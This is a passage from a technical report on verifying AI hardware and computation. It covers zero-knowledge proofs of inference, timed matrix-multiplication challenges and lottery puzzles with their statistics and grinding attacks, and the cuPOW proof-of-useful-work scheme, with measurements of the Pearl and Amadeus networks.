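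Training is harder to prove than inference because the proof must also cover the backward pass and the weight update. Xia and colleagues cite VeriLoRA, which proves single steps of low-rank fine-tuning, a method that trains only a small set of added weights. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving a step on an A100 took 122 to 249 seconds, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves only that a finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor. For a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens, the proof takes 131 seconds and the check takes less than half a second. These times are sums of benchmarks for separate operations, not measurements of a complete run.

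### A common error in proof software

Software that implements a sound protocol can still accept false proofs. In *Unfaithful claims*, Sheoran and Wik found the same error in six proof systems. The Fiat–Shamir hash must cover every value that affects the check, but these systems left some out, such as the program's public inputs. A forger could compute the challenges first and then solve for omitted values that made a false statement pass. Sheoran and Wik could use this to "prove" a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. The systems' developers fixed the error between October 2025 and March 2026.

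Such a forgery is easy in the 2 × 2 example. The prover with 51 in place of 50 needs a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 80. If it already knows that the verifier will choose z = 4, it can send 3 + 74z. The values at 0 and 1 are then 3 and 77, which add up to 80, and the value at 4 is 299, which is 97 modulo 101, the value the verifier expects.

FlashProve's developers reduced part of this risk by having a computer check the protocol's security proof, but according to Solberg they only tested the programs that implement the protocol. A verifier that draws its own random numbers online avoids this particular error. Freivalds' check is also short enough for an inspector to review the whole program in an afternoon.

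### Proofs inside the timed window

Solberg's software ran a pass of Qwen2.5-32B over 4,096 tokens, with 16 generated tokens, in 1.86 seconds and took another 92.5 seconds to prove it. If the verifier asked for such a pass and stopped the clock when the proof arrived, about 98% of the measured time would be spent on proving.

Proving also tests the wrong part of the chip. Xia and colleagues note that GPU provers run almost entirely on the integer units and until very recently left the tensor cores unused. If a chip's tensor cores ran at a tenth of their normal speed, the inference would take at most 18.6 seconds, and the total would rise from 94 to about 111 seconds. These figures leave out the matrix products that the prover repeats while it builds the proof. The chip would still meet a deadline with a 20% margin.

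A 20% margin might not be enough for honest provers. Solberg's first proof on a machine without compiled programs took 1,530 seconds, and *zkLLMPoT* reports slowdowns of up to 70 times when other users shared the GPU. Better software could also make the deadline obsolete. In Sable, recording the GPU's instructions for one layer and replaying them for the others cut the proving time from 133 to 106 seconds on the same hardware. A verifier that based its deadline on the best public prover would have to assume that a hostile state had no faster one.

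Thaler's protocol for a single product adds only a few milliseconds of computation, but it requires 15 rounds of messages. With a round-trip time of 50 milliseconds, these would take 0.75 seconds, ten times as long as the multiplication. The Fiat–Shamir transform would remove this delay, but the prover could then retry in private until a false proof passed. A soundness error of 2<sup>−55</sup> would be too high against a well-equipped prover, and reducing it would require a larger field, which makes each operation slower.

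### Commit by the deadline, prove later

The verifier can avoid all these problems by stopping the clock when it receives a commitment and giving the prover unlimited time to produce the proof. This makes the timed part much shorter. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, committing to all the intermediate values of a run took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM needs 388 seconds for a proof. The paper also replaces the full proof with Merkle openings of the values along paths through the network. The openings total about 3.4 megabytes and the verifier checks them in 12 milliseconds, but like other spot checks they can miss a small deviation.

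*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, proposes the same order for training. While the model trains, the developer publishes Merkle roots for six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step. An auditor later picks some steps, and the developer proves only those. The paper estimates that the commitments would add 0.5–1.5% to the cost of training and that making the arithmetic repeatable would add another 1.6–8.2%. No one has built the full system yet, and the paper estimates that a deployable proof of concept will take about three years.

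The commitment has to arrive on time because a later proof of correctness doesn't show when the prover did the work or how fast. A prover could ignore the deadline, do the computation a week later on a slow chip, and still produce a valid proof. When Solberg ran Sable with and without the replay of recorded instructions, the two proofs were byte-for-byte identical, although one run took 27 seconds longer. The prover calculates the proof from the inputs, the results and the random challenges, none of which depends on how long the calculation takes. Adding a timestamp wouldn't help, since the prover could choose it.

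The verifier has to establish timing with a fresh seed and its clock, because a later proof shows only that the committed values were correct. Whether a slower machine could have produced those values before the deadline depends on the computation. Thaler's protocol works with any multiplication algorithm and any number of chips, so it sets no minimum time. A verifiable delay function would set a minimum time because its many steps have to run one after another, but it would not test matrix multiplication.

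A proof also doesn't show which machine did the work. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that a developer could publish consistent commitments for "phantom computations" that its cluster never ran. They propose that auditors attach their own devices to the network between the machines and record hashes of the real traffic, which the later proofs would have to match. A single accelerator working on one matrix product sends no such traffic, so the verifier of a timed challenge has only the response time as evidence of which machine did the work.

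## Puzzles in which only winning products are checked

The challenges described so far set the prover a fixed amount of work. Monfared and colleagues' matrix puzzle works more like a lottery. Each product has a small chance of winning, and the prover keeps multiplying until it has a winner to report. The verifier can keep a chip busy for minutes and check only one product, but the solving times vary enormously, and the prover can cheat if the check accepts more than one answer. (Except where a source is named, the calculations and attacks in this section are the author's own.)

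### How the puzzle works

The verifier sends a seed and sets a difficulty d. The prover hashes the seed to get a starting value and then repeats these steps:

1. It expands the current value into two n × n matrices, A and B.
2. It multiplies them on its tensor cores to get C.
3. It hashes the seed, the current value and the whole of C together.
4. If the result, read as a number, is below a threshold, the prover has won and sends C with the number of the attempt. Otherwise it hashes the current value to get the next one and returns to step 1.

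A fraction 2<sup>−d</sup> of all possible hashes fall below the threshold. A good hash function behaves like a random draw, so each attempt wins with probability 2<sup>−d</sup>, and the prover needs 2<sup>d</sup> attempts on average. The verifier never sees the losing products. To check a win, it follows the chain of hashes to that attempt, generates the two matrices, confirms that the hash is below the threshold and runs Freivalds' check on C.

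The prover performs 2<sup>d</sup> × 2n³ operations on average. The verifier performs about 6kn² operations for k rounds of Freivalds' check, plus one short hash per attempt and the work of generating the matrices and hashing C. For n = 32,768 and d = 10, the prover computes 1,024 products on average, which would take an H100 about 73 seconds at its peak rate. Five rounds of checking still take 3.2 × 10<sup>10</sup> operations, so the prover does about 2.2 million times as many operations as the verifier, compared with 2,200 times for a single product.

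These figures exclude the hashing, which the prover must do on every attempt. An ordinary hash function processes its input in sequence, and at two gigabytes a second it would take 2.1 seconds to hash C, thirty times as long as the multiplication takes. A practical version would need a hash that the GPU can compute in parallel, such as the root of a Merkle tree.

### Why one fast win says little

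The chance that the first k attempts all lose is (1 − 2<sup>−d</sup>)<sup>k</sup>, which is close to e<sup>−k/2<sup>d</sup></sup> when d is large. If a chip makes R attempts a second, it makes Rt attempts in t seconds, so its solving time T satisfies

P(T > t) ≈ e<sup>−λt</sup>, with λ = R/2<sup>d</sup>

This is the exponential distribution. Its mean is 1/λ and, as *An Incentive-Compatible Semi-Parallel Proof-of-Work Protocol* (2025) notes, its variance is 1/λ², so its standard deviation equals its mean. The distribution is also memoryless, so a prover that has searched for five minutes without success has the same expected remaining wait as one that has just started.

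Cryptocurrencies need this randomness. *Equihash* (Biryukov and Khovratovich) explains that mining is a race, and that it would become centralised unless every miner had some chance of winning at any moment. To measure a chip's speed, however, a verifier needs a puzzle whose solving time varies little by chance.

In the example, the H100 wins after 73 seconds on average, but 10% of its wins come within 8 seconds and 5% take more than 218 seconds. One search in 1,024 succeeds on the first product, after 71 milliseconds. The minimum time for a single win is therefore the time for one product, however high the difficulty. If the verifier set a deadline of 218 seconds, a full-speed H100 would meet it 95% of the time, a chip with half the speed 78% of the time, and a chip with a tenth of the speed 26% of the time.

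Dividing the elapsed time by the attempt number would remove the randomness only if the prover computed a product at every attempt. The prover can skip products, because it can compute the chain of hashes almost instantly without them. A half-speed chip that tried only every second value would win at attempt number 2,048 on average, after computing 1,024 products, and would appear to run at full speed.

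### Estimating the speed from many wins

The verifier has to average the time over many wins, because the standard error of the average is the mean divided by the square root of the number of wins. Monfared and colleagues' basic rule compares the average time with 1/λ<sub>min</sub>, so a chip that runs at exactly the minimum rate λ<sub>min</sub> would fail nearly half the time.

Their appendix gives a better test. Let S be the total time for n wins. For a chip with rate λ, and ignoring network delay, 2λS follows the chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of the sum of 2n squared standard normal variables. The verifier accepts if

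S ≤ χ²<sub>2n,1−α</sub>/(2λ<sub>min</sub>) + nt<sub>0</sub>

Here χ²<sub>2n,1−α</sub> is the value that such a sum exceeds with probability α, and t<sub>0</sub> is the time allowed per win for network and processing delay. A chip running at exactly the minimum rate therefore fails with probability α. Monfared and colleagues recommend an α between 1% and 10% and at least about 20 wins. The verifier must send a fresh random value as soon as each win arrives, because otherwise the prover could work ahead on later puzzles.

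They also describe a version with a fixed duration, in which the verifier counts wins and compares the count with a Poisson distribution. In an hour, a full-speed H100 would win about 49 times on average, and with α = 5% the verifier would accept 38 or more wins. A chip running at 80% speed would still pass about 60% of the time.

The value of α limits only the false alarms. With 20 wins and α = 5%, a half-speed chip passes 7% of the time and a chip at 80% speed passes 72% of the time. To keep both kinds of error at 5%, the verifier needs about

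n = ((1.645 + 1.645)/ln(1/s))²

wins, where s is the slower chip's speed as a fraction of full speed. This follows because the logarithm of the average is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1/√n, and a normal variable lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its mean 5% of the time. For s = 0.8 the formula gives (3.29/0.223)², or roughly 217 wins. The verifier would accept an average up to 11% above the full-speed mean, whereas the slower chip's true mean is 25% above it.

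| Speed of the slower chip | Wins needed | Time for a full-speed H100 at d = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23 | 28 minutes |
| 80% | 217 | 4.4 hours |
| 90% | 975 | 20 hours |
| 95% | 4,100 | 3.5 days |

Lowering the difficulty shortens the test because each win takes less time and the number of wins needed hardly changes. At d = 3, the H100 would find 217 winning products in about two minutes. But the verifier would still have to fetch and check them all, and the transfer alone would take over 12 minutes on a 10-gigabit link.

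Puzzle designers have long known that the work needed to solve a puzzle can vary. The survey *Foundations, Properties, and Security Applications of Puzzles* (2019) describes the client puzzles of Juels and Brainard, which a server sets before it accepts a connection. Each puzzle consists of several small sub-puzzles, partly to allow finer control of the difficulty. *Bobtail* (2017) cites a puzzle by Coelho that uses a Merkle tree and takes an exact number of steps, so the work does not vary.

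A verifier that is online can get the same effect with matrices. It asks for exactly 1,024 products, stops timing when it receives one Merkle root for all of them, and then checks 44 random entries. A full-speed H100 takes 73 seconds and a chip at 80% speed takes 91, so one run is enough to tell them apart if other delays vary by much less than 18 seconds. The prover doesn't have to store all the products, because it can recompute the ones being checked in about three seconds. The lottery is more useful when nobody can question the prover afterwards, as on a blockchain.

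### What the experiments measured

Monfared and colleagues ran the matrix puzzle on an H100 with n = 32,768, 16-bit inputs and 32-bit sums, and set Freivalds' check to five rounds. Solving times followed an exponential distribution at both difficulties they tried.

They give more detailed figures for a similar puzzle on an NVIDIA T4, an older and smaller GPU. That puzzle uses Argon2id, a hash function that needs a lot of memory, instead of matrix multiplication. Over 1,000 solutions, the mean time was 18.8 seconds and the median was 13.2, close to the 13.0 expected from an exponential distribution with that mean. Each step of difficulty should double the mean. With 300 solutions at each of four levels, the means were 18.6, 41.9, 73.6 and 137.7 seconds, which rise by factors of 2.3, 1.8 and 1.9. Chance could easily explain the differences from 2, because each mean has a standard error of about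 6% even with 300 solutions.

Other work on the chip slows the search. On the T4, the mean search time rose from 19.0 seconds to 33.3 when the chip was also running TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, and to 51.6 with the larger Qwen2.5-7B. By the formula above, about 11 wins would be enough to distinguish a T4 running only the puzzle from one also running Qwen2.5-7B, with a 5% error rate in each direction. Larger models also caused longer delays for the matrix puzzle on the H100, as they competed with it for the tensor cores.

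The puzzle therefore measures spare capacity, which helps a verifier detect hidden workloads. But if the verifier only wants to know whether the chip exists and works, an honest owner still has to stop other jobs during the test or risk failing it.

Running the puzzle continuously also takes substantial resources. In ten-minute runs alongside five language models, the matrix puzzle noticeably increased power draw and took up GPU memory. At n = 32,768, the three matrices alone fill 8.6 gigabytes. Monfared and colleagues report that continuous tests of this kind also slowed the models' output.

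Their delay-function probe, in which the GPU runs many chains of steps, each step depending on the one before, has a much smaller spread. They describe its timing as nearly deterministic, so the verifier needs fewer samples. But the probe runs on the general-purpose units, so a chip with broken tensor cores could pass. The puzzle's spread comes from the lottery rather than the matrix product, whose running time on the H100 grew predictably with matrix size.

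A fourth probe tests memory. The GPU holds 60 gigabytes of random data and must hash it with a fresh random value at unpredictable times. In 550 tests on an H100, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host computer's memory. This test barely slowed the language models, but it occupies most of the GPU's memory.

Monfared and colleagues did not measure false-positive or false-negative rates, and they claim no cryptographic proof of correct execution. Their evidence on outsourcing is also limited. They write that the matrix puzzle naturally enforces execution on the device, but they rate its resistance to outsourcing as only medium in their comparison.

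An identical chip elsewhere would be especially hard to detect. If a remote H100 added 10 milliseconds to an average of 73 seconds, the verifier would need more than 500 million wins to detect the difference in the mean, which would take over a thousand years. Monfared and colleagues, discussing a separate fingerprinting method, accept outsourcing to a GPU of the same model, but a verifier looking for smuggled chips could not accept this.

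### Retrying the hash instead of the product

A tiny error in C gains a prover almost nothing in a plain challenge, but in a puzzle it can save the prover from computing a thousand products. The prover computes one product honestly, changes the last bit of one entry and hashes again. Each change gives it another 1-in-1,024 chance of winning. With a Merkle tree, each change requires recomputing only a few hashes, so a thousand tries take well under a millisecond on a GPU. The average solving time falls from 73 seconds to about 71 milliseconds, and a processor with a thousandth of an H100's speed would appear to match an honest H100.

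Biryukov and Khovratovich describe this as a grinding attack in *Egalitarian computing* (2016). They consider a puzzle in which the prover fills its memory with a long chain of blocks and the hash of the last block must meet a threshold. A cheating prover fills the memory once and then tries different values for the last block. Opening a random selection of blocks doesn't stop the attack, because the verifier is unlikely to pick the one altered block.

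The attack works on the matrix puzzle whenever the verifier accepts slightly different answers. The algorithm that Monfared and colleagues printed requires exact equality, but they suggest working modulo a large prime or, for floating-point numbers, accepting small differences. A tolerance like the one Alpay and Başaran calibrate would let the prover change the last bits of many entries, and about ten such bits are enough to find a win at d = 10. The 16-bit version that Monfared and colleagues tested would therefore be vulnerable if the verifier used a tolerance.

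Two honest chips that round differently would get different hashes even if the prover hashed only the leading digits of each entry. If the prover dropped the last eight bits of every entry, for example, about eight million of the billion entries would still lie so close to a rounding boundary that changing the last bit would change the rounded value.

The puzzle needs exactly one acceptable C for each attempt, which the small-integer matrices described earlier provide. The check must also catch a single wrong entry. Five rounds with 0/1 vectors miss such an error with probability 1/32. If the verifier treated each failed check as a possible hardware fault and sent a new puzzle, a cheater submitting products with one wrong entry would pass after about 32 tries, or 2.3 seconds of multiplication. One round modulo 2<sup>61</sup> − 1 makes this attack infeasible, as long as the verifier draws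 the random vector after the prover has fixed C.

### Other ways to bind the hash to the work

Some puzzles prevent retries that take little computation, without requiring a unique answer. *Equihash* uses a search problem whose best known algorithm leaves a recognisable pattern in its solutions, and the verifier accepts only solutions with this pattern. A matrix product has no such pattern, because C is the same whichever algorithm produced it. Komargodski and colleagues hash the intermediate results of the multiplication instead of the output, but their verifier has to repeat the multiplication.

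*Egalitarian computing* addresses this by making the retries part of the puzzle. The prover commits to all its blocks in a Merkle tree, then tries different numbers, called nonces, until a hash that depends on the tree's root, the nonce and some of the blocks meets the threshold. The same hashes determine which blocks the prover must open. If a fraction ε of the blocks is wrong, a cheater that must open L blocks has to search 1/(1 − ε)<sup>L</sup> times as long. The paper suggests L = 70 for its own memory-filling function.

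A matrix version could fix the number of products at 1,024 and add a short search at the end, in which a hash of the root and the nonce selects 70 entries to open. Skipping a fraction ε of the work saves 73ε seconds but lengthens the search by a factor of at least 1 + 70ε. If the honest search takes just over a second on average, skipping work never saves time overall. The random part of the solving time would then be about one second out of 74, and the prover could send everything in one message. However, specialised hashing hardware could shorten the search so much that skipping work would save time again, so an online verifier should still choose the entries itself.

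### Sending a hash or the whole matrix

One altered entry is enough to cheat, so the verifier has to test every entry of the winning product C. This requires all of C, not just its hash. The prover can send the attempt number and the winning hash first, which stops the clock, and then send C. The prover can't make up a hash below the threshold, because it would then have to find a matrix that produces that hash.

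For one chip, a transfer of 3.4 seconds every 73 seconds is manageable. A thousand chips running the puzzle continuously would produce about 14 wins a second, and sending those matrices would require about 470 gigabits a second.

If each attempt has a unique answer and the verifier owns a trusted accelerator, the prover needs to send only the attempt number. The verifier then computes the product and its hash. A made-up attempt number would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning. Since each product takes 71 milliseconds, one trusted H100 could check the wins of about a thousand chips running the puzzle continuously, if hashing and generating the matrices took little extra time.

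## Proofs of useful work from matrix multiplication

A *proof of useful work* is meant to let an honest owner pass a test like the matrix puzzle without pausing customers' jobs. The prover multiplies matrices that it needs to multiply anyway, such as those in a language model, and gets evidence of the work as a by-product. (Calculations and examples with no named source are the author's own.)

### Earlier attempts

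Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed proofs of work in 1992 as a defence against spam. The sender of an email would have to attach easy-to-check evidence of a moderate amount of computation. They already hoped for a scheme in which this computation "serves some additional purpose". Bitcoin later used proofs of work for its security, but the hashes its miners compute have no other use.

The evidence in a proof of useful work has to come from the useful computation itself. Komargodski and colleagues show that running a separate hash search alongside the useful job fails, because a cheater can skip the job and do only the search. If the search takes c times as long as the job, an honest prover needs 1 + c times as long as the job alone, while the cheater needs only c times as long. At c = 0.1, the search adds little to the honest prover's time, but the cheater is eleven times as fast. Raising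 c to 10 cuts the cheater's speed advantage to 10%, but the honest prover then takes eleven times as long as the job requires.

Marshall Ball and three co-authors first formalized proofs of useful work in 2017. Their scheme let the prover choose its own problem, but the prover had to solve many instances to prove that it had solved one. They withdrew every claim of usefulness in a 2018 version. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, wrote in 2019 that a proof of useful work was "probably not feasible". IOG later announced a blockchain protocol based on proof of useful work, with a security proof, in *Introducing Ofelimos*, but Komargodski and colleagues know of no earlier scheme that was truly useful and let the miner choose the problem.

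### Adding noise and removing it

Letting the prover choose A and B is risky, because it could pick matrices whose product it already knows, or matrices full of zeros. Komargodski and colleagues' protocol, cuPOW, therefore adds noise that the prover can't choose. The prover hashes the verifier's seed together with A and B, expands the hash into two noise matrices E and F, and computes

C′ = (A + E)(B + F)

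Any change to A or B also changes the noise, so the prover can't fit its matrices to noise it has already seen.

If every entry of E and F is random, this is the simple scheme described earlier, which forces the prover to multiply two random matrices whatever A and B were. But an honest prover wants AB, and to get it, it has to remove the noise:

AB = C′ − AF − E(B + F)

Both corrections are full matrix products, so the honest prover does three multiplications. A cheater that has no use for AB does one.

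cuPOW makes the corrections cheap by using noise of low rank. Each noise matrix is the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one, E = E<sub>L</sub>E<sub>R</sub> and F = F<sub>L</sub>F<sub>R</sub>, whose shared dimension r is much smaller than n. The prover computes AF as (AF<sub>L</sub>)F<sub>R</sub> and E(B + F) as E<sub>L</sub>(E<sub>R</sub>(B + F)), so every step involves a thin matrix and takes about 2n²r operations. Building the noise and removing it takes six such steps, or 12n²r operations. Compared with the 2n³ of the main product, the overhead is 6r/n, which is 1.2% for n = 32,768 and r = 64.

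Take the matrices used earlier, A = (1, 2; 3, 4) and B = (5, 6; 7, 8), with r = 1. Suppose the hash gives E = (1, 1; 2, 2), which is the column (1; 2) times the row (1, 1), and F = (2, 1; 0, 0), which is the column (1; 0) times the row (2, 1). The noisy product is

(2, 3; 5, 6) × (7, 7; 7, 8) = (35, 38; 77, 83)

The corrections are AF = (2, 1; 6, 3) and E(B + F) = (14, 15; 28, 30). Subtracting both leaves (19, 22; 43, 50), which is AB.

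Low-rank noise creates a new problem if the prover hashes only the output C′. A cheater can set A and B to zero, so that C′ equals EF. The cheater can then compute EF as E<sub>L</sub>(E<sub>R</sub>F<sub>L</sub>)F<sub>R</sub>, starting with the small r × r matrix in the middle. At n = 32,768 and r = 64, this takes about 510 times fewer operations than the full multiplication.

### Hashing the steps instead of the result

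cuPOW solves this by hashing the intermediate results. The prover divides the matrices into blocks of r × r entries. It builds each block of C′ step by step, adding the product of one block of A + E and one block of B + F at a time. The values after every step form the *transcript*, which contains (n/r)³ blocks.

In the small example, each block is a single number. After the first step the four running totals are 14, 14, 35 and 35, and after the second they are 35, 38, 77 and 83. The prover hashes all eight numbers, while a hash of the output would cover only the last four.

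The cheater with zero matrices can still use the low-rank structure, but this no longer saves any work, because it has to produce a full n × n matrix of running totals after each of the n/r steps. Each matrix takes about 2n²r operations, so all n/r of them take about 2n³, as many as the honest multiplication.

Hashing the steps also prevents the single-bit retries described in the previous section. The verifier recomputes the hashed values exactly, so a changed bit fails the check. If the prover changes A or B instead, it gets new noise and has to multiply again.

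### How hard the transcript is to fake

No one has proved that a prover must do the full multiplication to get the transcript. Security depends on a new conjecture that, for two random matrices of rank r, no algorithm computes all the intermediate blocks substantially faster than the best general method.

Komargodski and colleagues prove that any single r × r block of the noise is almost uniformly random. Each step of the transcript therefore involves multiplying two random blocks, and no one knows how to do that faster than ordinary block multiplication. The blocks are not independent, because they all come from the same few thin matrices. A cheater might use these relations to derive some blocks from others, but Komargodski and colleagues expect that solving the linear equations this requires would be as hard as the multiplication it would replace.

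The main reason to doubt the conjecture is that it is new and the proven minimum is much lower than the honest prover's work. The transcript contains n³/r numbers, and writing them down takes at least that many operations. With r = 64, the honest prover performs 128 times as many. In theory, fast methods for thin matrices come close to the minimum when r is small, so the conjecture holds almost by definition in that case. But these methods are too slow in practice, and the minimum doesn't rule out a practical method that is, say, five times as fast as the ordinary one.

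The formal definition of security is also too loose for a hardware test. In the 2026 version, a prover that does some fraction of the honest work can win at most a constant times that fraction of the honest wins, but the definition doesn't fix the constant. A trick that tripled a prover's speed would therefore be consistent with the definition, yet it would let a chip with a third of the required speed pass. Komargodski and colleagues conjecture informally that no cheater gains a significant advantage, and a verifier would have to rely on this stronger claim.

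### The measured overhead

Komargodski and colleagues timed cuPOW with 8-bit integers and r = 64 on matrices with the shapes of real language-model layers. A always had 32,768 rows. The table compares the times with those of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard library. The last column counts only the operations that the noise adds.

| Layer | Size of B | cuBLAS | cuPOW | Extra time | Extra operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
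| Llama 70B, attention output | 8,192 × 8,192 | 3.52 ms | 4.39 ms | 24.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama 70B, MLP gate and up | 8,192 × 57,344 | 26.21 ms | 28.25 ms | 7.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama 70B, MLP down | 28,672 × 8,192 | 10.68 ms | 13.90 ms | 30.1% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, attention output | 16,384 × 7,168 | 5.44 ms | 7.31 ms | 34.3% | 3.0% |

The extra time is several times what one would expect from the operation count, probably because the added steps read and write whole matrices but do little arithmetic on each entry. The choice of software can affect running time as much as the noise does. On the MLP gate and up layer, cuPOW was 32% faster than the multiplication routine in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, even though vLLM's routine adds no noise.

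All these layers process a large batch at once. If a model generates one token for each of 64 users, A has only 64 rows, and adding and removing the noise takes about twice as many operations as the product itself. cuPOW therefore suits training and processing long prompts much better than generating text for a few users.

The prover can avoid some of the hashing. Komargodski and colleagues point out that a model's weights don't change during inference, so the prover can hash them once in advance. During training, each layer's inputs follow from the previous layer's, so a prover could in principle commit to the first layer's inputs and let the verifier recompute the rest.

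### Checking only a winning tile

The basic verifier in cuPOW receives A and B, derives the noise and repeats the whole multiplication. Even if it checks only winners, it needs an accelerator or a long time. The prover could also attach a succinct proof that the verifier would have accepted. Komargodski and colleagues suggest this for a blockchain, where wins are rare enough to justify the extra computation needed to produce the proof.

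A cheaper option follows from another of their suggestions, which is to hash each block separately and treat each hash as its own lottery ticket. The verifier then needs to recompute only the winning block. Pearl, a blockchain based on cuPOW, works in a similar way. Basu (2026), in *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, describes the steps:

1. The miner commits to two matrices of integers from −64 to 64.
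2. It derives the noise from the commitment and adds it.
3. It multiplies the noisy matrices in chunks of R terms, where R is the rank of the noise.
4. It combines the entries of each tile, a small block of the output, by XOR (a bitwise operation) and adds the results to a running value, which Pearl calls the jackpot.
5. If the hash of a tile's jackpot falls below the target, the miner opens the parts of the two matrices that produced the tile, using Merkle proofs.

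The verifier checks that the entries are in range, checks the Merkle proofs, recomputes the tile and compares the hash with the target. For n = 32,768, rank 64 and tiles of 64 × 64, it needs 64 rows of A and 64 columns of B, about 4.2 megabytes. Deriving the noise for these rows and columns and multiplying them takes about 0.8 billion operations, or 0.08 seconds on a processor core that sustains ten billion a second. Five rounds of Freivalds' check on the whole product would take 40 times as many operations. Philpot (2026), in *Pearl (PRL)*, adds that miners wrap the result in a zero-knowledge proof so that the rest of the network can check it with little computation.

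The XOR step avoids hashing the full transcript, which fills 2.2 terabytes at this size. Hashing all of it at ten billion 64-byte steps a second would take 3.4 seconds, nearly a hundred times as long as the 8-bit multiplication takes on an H100. XOR takes far less work, but the conjecture must then also assume that a miner can't find the XOR of a tile's entries without computing the tile. This assumption is false for the lowest bit, which depends only on whether the sum of the entries is odd, because there is a quick way to find that sum. The higher bits depend on carries, for which there is no obvious shortcut.

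Pearl also differs from the theory in using ordinary small integers, whereas the proof that each noise block looks random assumes a finite field. The limit of 64 presumably leaves room for the noise within eight bits.

### Why floating-point numbers are harder

Basis Desk's *Pearl Unveils AI Proof-of-Useful-Work Blockchain* (2026) is an AI-generated news report on the white paper that Pearl Research Labs released in November. It says Pearl's network still handles only exact integer products. Pearl plans an upgrade to support BF16, FP8 and the 4-bit format FP4, and intends to publish a specification and analysis before miners vote on the upgrade. Until then, neither most training nor floating-point inference can produce these proofs.

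Rounding discards some digits of the noisy product, so subtracting the corrections would no longer give exactly AB. The verifier would also have to reproduce the miner's rounding bit for bit to get the same hash.

Komargodski and colleagues propose a different kind of noise that might help with the first problem. The prover multiplies A by a random rotation R and B by R<sup>T</sup>, then computes (AR)(R<sup>T</sup>B). Because RR<sup>T</sup> is the identity matrix, the rotations cancel in the final product and the prover has no noise to remove, but the intermediate blocks are still scrambled. Applying the rotation takes only about n² log n operations. However, a rotated zero matrix is still zero, so the prover would have to show that its matrices have high rank, or add a random permutation of the identity matrix to them. The scheme also depends on its own conjecture and has not yet been extended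 to real arithmetic.

### Measurements of the Pearl network

Omri Weinstein and Ilan Komargodski, two of cuPOW's inventors, founded Pearl with Idan Sugarman. Philpot dates the network's launch to 27 April 2026, but Basu puts it at about March. Together AI, a company that rents out AI computing, began selling access to a Gemma model in May at more than 25% below its usual price, covering the discount with Pearl's currency.

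In June, Basu reported that the network was running at 24 exahashes (24 × 10<sup>18</sup> hashes) a second. The unit comes from Bitcoin, but here it measures matrix work. An RTX 3090, a consumer card from 2020, completes about three million tiles a second, which counts as about 75 trillion hashes. The network's reported rate is therefore equivalent to about 320,000 RTX 3090s, which would draw an estimated 112 megawatts.

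Basu then tested whether the network requires the work to be useful. Proofs made from random matrices passed Pearl's verification software in all 20 local trials. On the live network, a mining pool accepted 44 shares from Basu's own miner, which also uses random matrices. (A share is a partial result that a pool accepts as evidence of a member's work.) An RTX 3090 produced three of the shares, and AMD's MI300X data-centre chip produced 41. The abstract also lists an ordinary processor and an Apple chip, but the detailed results show only speed tests for these, not accepted shares. The AMD shares contradict Philpot's statement that only NVIDIA chips can mine Pearl.

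None of this breaks the protocol. Komargodski and colleagues designed cuPOW to be equally hard for any choice of matrices, including zeros, and Pearl's reference miner draws random numbers. The verifier also can't easily tell real weights from fake ones. Basu compared their kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, and found 3.33 for simulated model weights and 1.79 for uniformly random entries. But a miner could raise the second figure to 2.97 with almost no extra work by drawing entries from a bell curve.

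Miners also have an incentive to skip the useful part. In the cuPOW timings above, removing the noise takes 8–15% of the total time, and a miner that doesn't want the product can skip this step. Basu estimates that running real inference alongside the mining would reduce the mining rate by 10–30%.

Basu concludes that the network produces no useful AI computation. The evidence makes this likely for most miners but doesn't establish it for all. Basu searched the most common mining program for text related to AI software and found none, but admits that this is not conclusive. The study also covers 8,012 workers from a pool with about 21% of the network's capacity, but by the speed classes in Basu's table, these workers supplied only about 4–6% of the network's capacity. Philpot agrees that nobody requested most of the output, but describes Together AI's service as real inference that also yields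 mining proofs. Basu says that Together AI's chips do the inference separately and that mining income only subsidises the price. Tom's Hardware's *AI cryptomining network's 320,000 RTX 3090-class GPUs allegedly burn 112 megawatts*, which reported the study in June, includes no comment from Pearl.

A hardware test doesn't much depend on whether anyone needed the matrix product. Random matrices keep the tensor cores just as busy as a customer's, and a prover with no customers can use them to fill idle time. Such a proof is therefore not evidence that a data centre is running the AI service it claims to run.

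### Amadeus and the cost of a thin shape

Amadeus, another blockchain, also advertises useful work. *Powering Verifiable AI Compute Across the Agent Economy* (2025), an announcement by its partner zkVerify, says Amadeus uses "Useful Proof of Work" for mining. The most detailed description comes from a hackathon entry, TAIKAI's *Amadeus MatMul Solver*, rather than from Amadeus, so the live network may work differently.

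In this description, the miner expands a 240-byte seed into a 16 × 50,240 matrix and a 50,240 × 16 matrix of 8-bit integers. It multiplies them to get a 16 × 16 result, hashes the solution, and wins if the hash meets the target. Freivalds' check confirms the product. Both matrices come from the seed, so the miner can't put in a customer's data, and the work is useful only in that it resembles AI arithmetic.

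The shape is a poor choice for Freivalds' check. By the formula for rectangular matrices given earlier, the saving of one round is

1/(1/16 + 1/50,240 + 1/16) ≈ 8

Five rounds of the check save a factor of only 1.6 over computing the whole product, which takes the solver 2.9 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, so the verifier hardly needs the check. A weak check would do harm, because a miner could change single entries of the result and hash again, as in the retry attack on the matrix puzzle.

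The shape is also a poor test of an AI chip. The product takes 26 million operations, which an H100 would finish in 13 nanoseconds at its peak 8-bit rate. Expanding the seed into 1.6 megabytes of matrix entries takes about 25,000 hashing steps, or 2.5 microseconds at the earlier assumed speed of ten billion steps a second. This is nearly 200 times as long as the multiplication, so the tensor cores would sit idle more than 99% of the time. A chip whose tensor cores ran at a tenth of their normal speed would score almost as well as one running at full speed.

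### From wins to hardware

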